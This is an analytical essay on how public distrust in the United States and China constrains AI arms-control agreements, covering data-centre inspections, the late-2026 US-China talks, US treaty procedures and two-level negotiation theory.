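Critics of the Iran deal said that its 24-day limit gave Iran time to hide illegal work, and critics of an AI agreement could also easily object that nobody can inspect a data centre that isn't on the list. The complaint would be fair, because supporters could not honestly promise that satellites would find every small site. They could argue that a small site would not matter much yet, but this argument would get weaker each year if training kept getting cheaper.

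As the worked example showed, better detection does little to persuade people who doubt that violations would be punished. Remote off switches might persuade some of them, because the punishment would not depend on sanctions that other countries might abandon. But Ansari expects many states to reject a switch that others control, and Americans might well object if China had a say over American chips. One suggestion is to require several countries to agree before anyone could use the switch. That would make the switch more acceptable but less certain to work.

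### Foreign inspectors at home

China would expect the same access to American data centres that Americans get to Chinese ones. The draft would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run above 10²² operations. An American company might therefore need a Chinese official's signature to train a model. In Li's survey, Americans trusted the Chinese government least on AI, so this could be the least popular clause in the agreement.

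To include this objection in the worked example, we can subtract a penalty C for the intrusion. With a 90 percent chance of detection and full faith in the response, the agreement was worth +1.6 to the cynic who gave the rival a 30 percent chance of complying. If C is 3, the value falls to −1.4 and the cynic opposes the agreement again. A trusting voter who puts compliance at 90 percent would value the agreement at 7 without inspections and 5.8 with them, so would still support it, but less strongly. Intrusive inspection therefore helps politically only if the people it reassures don't also hate having inspectors at home. In the United States they may often be the same people, because those who worry most about China tend to want the US government in charge.

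No study described here measured how large this loss of support would be. The broad support for a UN-monitored ban on autonomous weapons suggests that most Americans don't object to international monitors in general, though they might object to Chinese inspectors. An AI agreement would probably need protections for American companies similar to those that senators attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

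The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already limits what inspectors can do. They could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and would have only supervised access to training data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could still leak secrets, and that governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers and data centres to control their own citizens. They argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse for both safety and freedom. That argument will persuade people who share their fears about AI, but people who think those fears are exaggerated would see only the surveillance.

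Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to inspect. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated equipment and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might consider this unfair. China could also claim lighter checks for its own military sites, where Americans who expect it to cheat would most want inspections.

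## How far public doubt limits governments negotiating on AI

As of late 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about serious incidents, while Britain and the UN Secretary-General want countries to adopt common safety rules. No government is negotiating over foreign inspectors in data centres, and none of these efforts yet lets one state check whether another is keeping its commitments, so Americans who expect China to cheat have had little to object to.

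### The talks in late 2026

After Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two steps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

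A channel for reporting AI incidents doesn't limit anyone's AI, so a country can gain little by breaking the agreement except by keeping quiet about an accident. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't limit weapons either, and it needed neither inspectors nor a Senate vote.

Trump was less cooperative in public. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later posted that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials that same week.

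Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government published details. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The next day Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention military decisions.

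Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the military promise would work. Inspectors would struggle to check it because the same targeting software might wait for an officer's approval or fire without it, and the only difference could be a setting that someone can change in seconds.

Britain and the UN have been more specific about checks. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states on 23 November to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks.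 Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

| Initiative | What countries would promise | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (agreed, September) | To discuss risks and report incidents | Nothing published |
| Shenzhen guardrails (agreed in outline, November) | Human control of AI; by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions | Nothing published |
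| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Human control, openness about risks, fast reporting of incidents, keeping AI from bad actors | Independent experts would check that developers are managing risks |
| UN framework (proposed) | Shared safety measures, testing and transparency | Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models |

The British and UN plans would check AI companies and their models, but not whether governments keep their promises. Guterres told the Security Council that countries need common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A Chinese company could pass an independent safety test while a Chinese military laboratory trained a forbidden model. Company tests would therefore do little to reassure Americans who distrust Beijing.

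According to Roytburg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed at the Security Council in September that countries start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would probably gain support, but it is an odd choice for building confidence in verification, because a small laboratory is even easier to hide than a small data centre.

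Enforcement has had less attention. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, to enter markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. A country could use either measure without the offender's consent. Both work on companies that want to sell abroad, but they would not deter a secret government project.

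### What a president can sign

A limit on AI development binding on both countries would need a firmer legal form than a summit announcement. An American president can choose among four such forms, and public opinion can affect each one at a different stage.

| Form | Who must approve | Whose opinion matters most | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | Voters who can influence the last few undecided senators | A president can withdraw under the treaty's terms |
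| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both chambers, though opponents can usually force a 60-vote hurdle in the Senate | Voters in closely contested states and districts | A president may be able to withdraw, but any law that Congress passed to carry it out stays in force until repeal |
| Executive agreement | The president | The president's own supporters | The next president can end it |
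| Political promise | The president | The president's own supporters | Either side can drop it without breaking the law |

Neither party has held two thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both. Thirty-four senators can block one, and the 17 least populous states, with about 7 percent of the population, elect that many. Those states include both Vermont and Wyoming and would never vote as a bloc, but their share of the Senate helps explain why a treaty with 80 percent support in a national poll can fall short of 67 votes.

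Treaties are hard to pass, but presidents have left them without a Senate vote. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to dismiss the case. Congress can try to make leaving harder. Since December 2023, a law has barred presidents from taking the United States out of NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although a president might challenge it in court.

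A 1961 law forbids the American government to commit to militarily significant limits on its forces or weapons except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. SALT I's limits on offensive missiles became binding by the second route in 1972, through a vote of both chambers. A ban on autonomous weapons would clearly fall under the law, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a cap on training commercial AI models would.

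A president can avoid a vote in Congress by acting alone, but then has less to offer the other side. In March 2015, during the Iran nuclear talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Informal promises can last longer when both sides find them useful. SALT II never entered into force, but the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would respect its limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

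AI makes it harder to avoid Congress, because private companies own most of the data centres. A president's promise to Xi doesn't oblige an American company to stop a training run or admit a foreign inspector. Congress had to pass a law in 1998 before chemical weapons inspectors could inspect American factories, and an AI agreement that relied on inspectors would probably need one too. A president might claim emergency powers over the companies instead, but they would probably sue. So presidents can set up hotlines and exchange promises of human control without much regard for public opinion, but they are unlikely to get the intrusive checks that doubters want without winning votes in Congress.

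### Negotiating at two tables

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home who can accept or reject the result. Each government has a "win-set", the range of agreements that could get approval at home, and a deal is possible only where the two ranges overlap.

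The 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections shows how a win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, limits negotiators. Suppose the Senate would have accepted a comprehensive ban only with at least seven inspections a year, and Soviet leaders would have accepted at most three. Then no number would have suited both, however much Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted a treaty. If Americans had trusted Moscow more, the Senate's minimum might have dropped to three, making a deal possible.

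Americans' distrust of China rules out AI agreements with weak checks, and their dislike of having Chinese officials in American data centres rules out some agreements with strong checks. The remaining options may be few, and Beijing must also be able to accept one of them.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government cheats because it gains by cheating, from involuntary defection, in which it means to comply but can't get the agreement approved or carried out at home. Americans mostly worry that China will cheat on purpose. After the Iran deal, Chinese officials have at least as much reason to worry that an American president will sign in good faith and that Congress or the next president will undo the agreement. Strong public doubt in the United States may therefore weaken American negotiators' position before any vote, because Beijing will offer less for a promise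 that may not survive the next election.

Opposition at home can also help a negotiator. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain from "the power to bind oneself". If one side can prove that it is unable to accept less, the other has to choose between those terms and no deal. An American negotiator could tell Beijing, probably truthfully, that no Senate would approve an AI treaty without inspectors, and Chinese officials could see from the polls that this wasn't a bluff.

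American public opinion is close to ideal for negotiating AI inspections with China. Broad support for limits suggests that a good agreement could pass, so China has a reason to keep talking. Because distrust is also widespread, an agreement without verification would probably fail, which gives China a reason to concede on inspections. US negotiators would have nothing to offer if the public opposed any agreement, and they could not cite public opinion as a reason to insist on inspections if Americans trusted China completely.

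Schelling's tactic of using constraints at home as leverage abroad has rarely worked as well as the theory suggests. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a set of case studies edited by Peter Evans, Harold Jacobson and Robert Putnam, found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and seldom gained much when they did. The tactic also assumes that the other side has room to make concessions, which Moscow did not have in 1963. A president who encourages distrust of China to gain leverage might find it hard to reduce that distrust when a treaty needs public support.

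### Does public doubt block agreements?

There is little historical evidence that voters who expect cheating keep their leaders from signing arms control treaties. The INF Treaty passed despite widespread expectations of Soviet cheating. SALT II is the strongest candidate for a treaty blocked by public doubt, but Graham disagrees with Kreps's team about whether public opinion had doomed it.

Doubt has had a clearer effect on the contents of agreements, such as the inspections Washington demanded in 1963 and the Senate's conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Similar pressure, though mainly from senators, has made dovish presidents offer extra military spending to get agreements ratified, which is known as the ratification premium.

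Public distrust isn't needed to explain why the 2026 talks were vague and why Trump hasn't negotiated binding limits on AI, because he doesn't seem to want them. On the morning of the September summit he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Public distrust could have led to the same result, since a hotline and a promise of human control need no approval from Congress and would suit a government that feared a fight over Chinese compliance.

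### Are officials the real sceptics?

Another view is that the doubt about agreements lies with politicians and officials, who cite the public as cover. Some research on how leaders perceive public opinion supports this. Steven Kull and I. M. Destler interviewed American policymakers for *Misreading the Public* (1999) and found that many believed the public wanted to withdraw from world affairs, when polls showed broad support for the UN and for sharing burdens with allies. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, found a similar error in domestic politics, where state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they were.

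Honestly misjudging public opinion is different from using it as an excuse. A senator who wrongly believes that voters reject any deal with China would respond to a good poll, but one who opposes the deal anyway would find another reason to reject it. The 1999 test ban vote looks more like the second case, because Republican senators rejected a treaty that their own party's voters leaned towards.

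But officials may not differ much from the public. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which leaders and ordinary people had received the same treatment, and found that the two groups mostly reacted in similar ways. He also examined 43 years of foreign policy surveys and concluded that many of the gaps in attitudes come from leaders' demographics (they are more often male and highly educated, for instance) rather than their expertise. If so, replacing officials with a random sample of citizens would change AI policy less than critics of Washington might hope.

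The leaders of the AI debate in 2026 disagree about how fast to move. Several executives have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September, Trump gathered executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. Voters are more united, with a large majority wanting companies to slow down or stop.

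Trump's usual argument is about losing the AI race, and in September he did not claim that China would cheat. He said he wanted to leave AI where it was, and added, "That is China's position also." Hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. The cheating argument would be more useful against a treaty, and opponents will probably make it once there is a treaty to oppose.

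Official criticism of a treaty may reduce public support for it. Stephen Herzog and Jonathan Baron, who ran the 2016 test ban survey, later tested this with Rebecca Davis Gibbons in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022). They surveyed 1,219 Americans about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which outlaws nuclear weapons and which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The American government had campaigned against the treaty, saying in a 2017 joint statement with Britain and France that it "clearly disregards the realities of the international security environment". The researchers randomly assigned people to read different messages against the treaty, including arguments like those of American officials, and compared their support with that of people who had read none.

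The treaty was popular at first, and officials' arguments against it reduced support. Politicians can therefore help create the public scepticism they later cite as a constraint. A poll taken after a government has attacked an agreement doesn't show what people would have thought without the attack.

The experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a real debate. Respondents read attacks on the treaty, but in a ratification fight supporters would answer them. Most people also knew little about the nuclear ban treaty, whereas many already have firm views about China. Those views could make an official warning more persuasive, or they could limit its effect because most Americans already expect China to break its word.

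### Support that few people vote on

The last view is that most people want agreements but hardly anyone chooses candidates because of them. This fits the American record best. Few people were following the 1999 Senate vote or the end of New START, so politicians could ignore large majorities without expecting voters to punish them.

The same indifference ought to let a president sign an unpopular deal, but the two sides rarely care equally. Suppose 70 percent of voters favour an AI treaty and 30 percent oppose it, and that 2 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents would change their vote because of it. Signing would gain the president 1.4 percent of the electorate and lose 3 percent, even though the treaty is 40 points ahead in the polls. The Iran deal had the same kind of imbalance.

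Politicians also have to consider what voters might think later. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), the political scientist V. O. Key called this latent opinion, the views that people don't yet hold but would form if someone raised the issue. A senator who votes for an AI treaty with China has to consider the attack advertisements that would run if China were caught with a hidden data centre, but one who votes against it will probably never have to answer for a later accident, because nobody could prove that the treaty would have prevented it.

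One visible violation can easily turn people who expect cheating against an agreement, so even a deal with 70 percent support is politically risky for whoever signs it. Better inspections reduce this risk by deterring cheating, but they also add to it by making it more likely that any cheating will become public while the politicians who backed the agreement are still in office.

Public attention to AI could grow in a way that attention to warhead limits did not, because many people use AI at work, worry about losing a job to it or fear that it could destroy humanity. The nuclear freeze movement helped push Reagan back to arms talks, and an AI movement might likewise lead to negotiations without settling what inspectors are allowed to see.

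### Public opinion in China

Chinese leaders don't have to win a competitive election or persuade an independent legislature, and they can censor critics of an agreement. Public opinion therefore rules out fewer agreements for them than for an American president. The armed forces, the security services and the technology companies may still resist foreign inspection, and outsiders see little of those arguments.

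Public opinion can matter to China's leaders because nationalist anger may turn into protest against the government. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Beijing allows nationalist protests when it wants to show resolve and suppresses them when it wants to keep room for compromise. The authorities allowed demonstrations after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but stopped them after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Allowing protests is a credible signal because they are risky to stop once they have begun.

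Beijing has its own version of Schelling's tactic. Instead of warning that a senate would reject foreign inspectors, Chinese negotiators could say that the public would see the inspectors as a humiliation, and the government could let some anger appear online to support the claim. American negotiators would then have to judge how much of the anger was real.

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Weiss and Allan Dafoe used survey experiments to test Chinese reactions to territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had first explicitly threatened force, so Chinese leaders can lose public approval by backing down. But approval rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success. If the same holds for AI, Beijing could accept a limit and lose little support by presenting it as patience.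 However, territory is a much more emotional subject than computing, and people may give guarded answers to any survey about their government.

China's leaders also have reasons to care about opinion in other countries. In July 2026, Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. At the Security Council in September, one founding member, Pakistan, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg read as a criticism of American chip controls. China presents itself as the defender of access to AI, so it would find it awkward to sign a deal with Washington that restricted other countries' access to chips.

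Those controls also suggest a limit to how far the two governments can separate AI safety from the rest of their rivalry. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicted that the new curbs and shifting politics in Washington would test the truce. The export controls give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that the United States wants an agreement that would restrict both countries equally.
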